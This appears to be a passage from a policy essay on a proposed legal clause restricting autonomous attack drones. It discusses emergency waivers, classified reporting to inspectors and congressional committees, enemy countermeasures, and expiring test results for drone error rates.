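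The clause would also forbid some attacks that the law of armed conflict allows. For example, an enemy battalion might be about to overrun an allied town while a single civilian car remained within reach of the search area, and the military advantage of attacking could easily justify the risk. Congress could let the Secretary waive paragraph 3 in such an emergency, provided that the committees receive the record within days. Waivers might become routine, but the committees could count them. It is reasonable to forgo some lawful attacks for a limit that inspectors can apply, as long as the waiver exists for the worst cases.

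The Pentagon would also object that the records reveal its tactics, and that an enemy who learned the time limits could wait until they expired. The clause makes the rule public but keeps the contents of each record secret, and the inspector general and the committees already handle classified material. Their limited independence is a more serious weakness. Federal law allows the Secretary to halt an inspector general's audit to protect operational plans, though he must tell Congress, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. Secret findings would also leave outsiders without the precedents that give other vague standards their meaning. An enemy would learn little from an annual public count of missions, exceptions and civilian casualties, and the count would show whether unsupervised attacks had become normal.

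Enemies would adapt to the clause. They could jam the drones to make them stop attacking, or park tanks beside farms so that exception (b) never applied. Using civilians as shields is a war crime, but armies do it, and they can exploit the proportionality rule the same way. Adaptation also makes test results unreliable. Russian and Ukrainian crews have welded cages and metal sheets over their tanks, which changes how the tanks look on camera, so an error rate from 9,000 trials in the spring may be badly wrong by autumn.

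Test results should therefore expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the logs record more mistakes than the tests predicted. A drone that sends back no images gives the least warning that its error rate has risen, so its test results should expire soonest.
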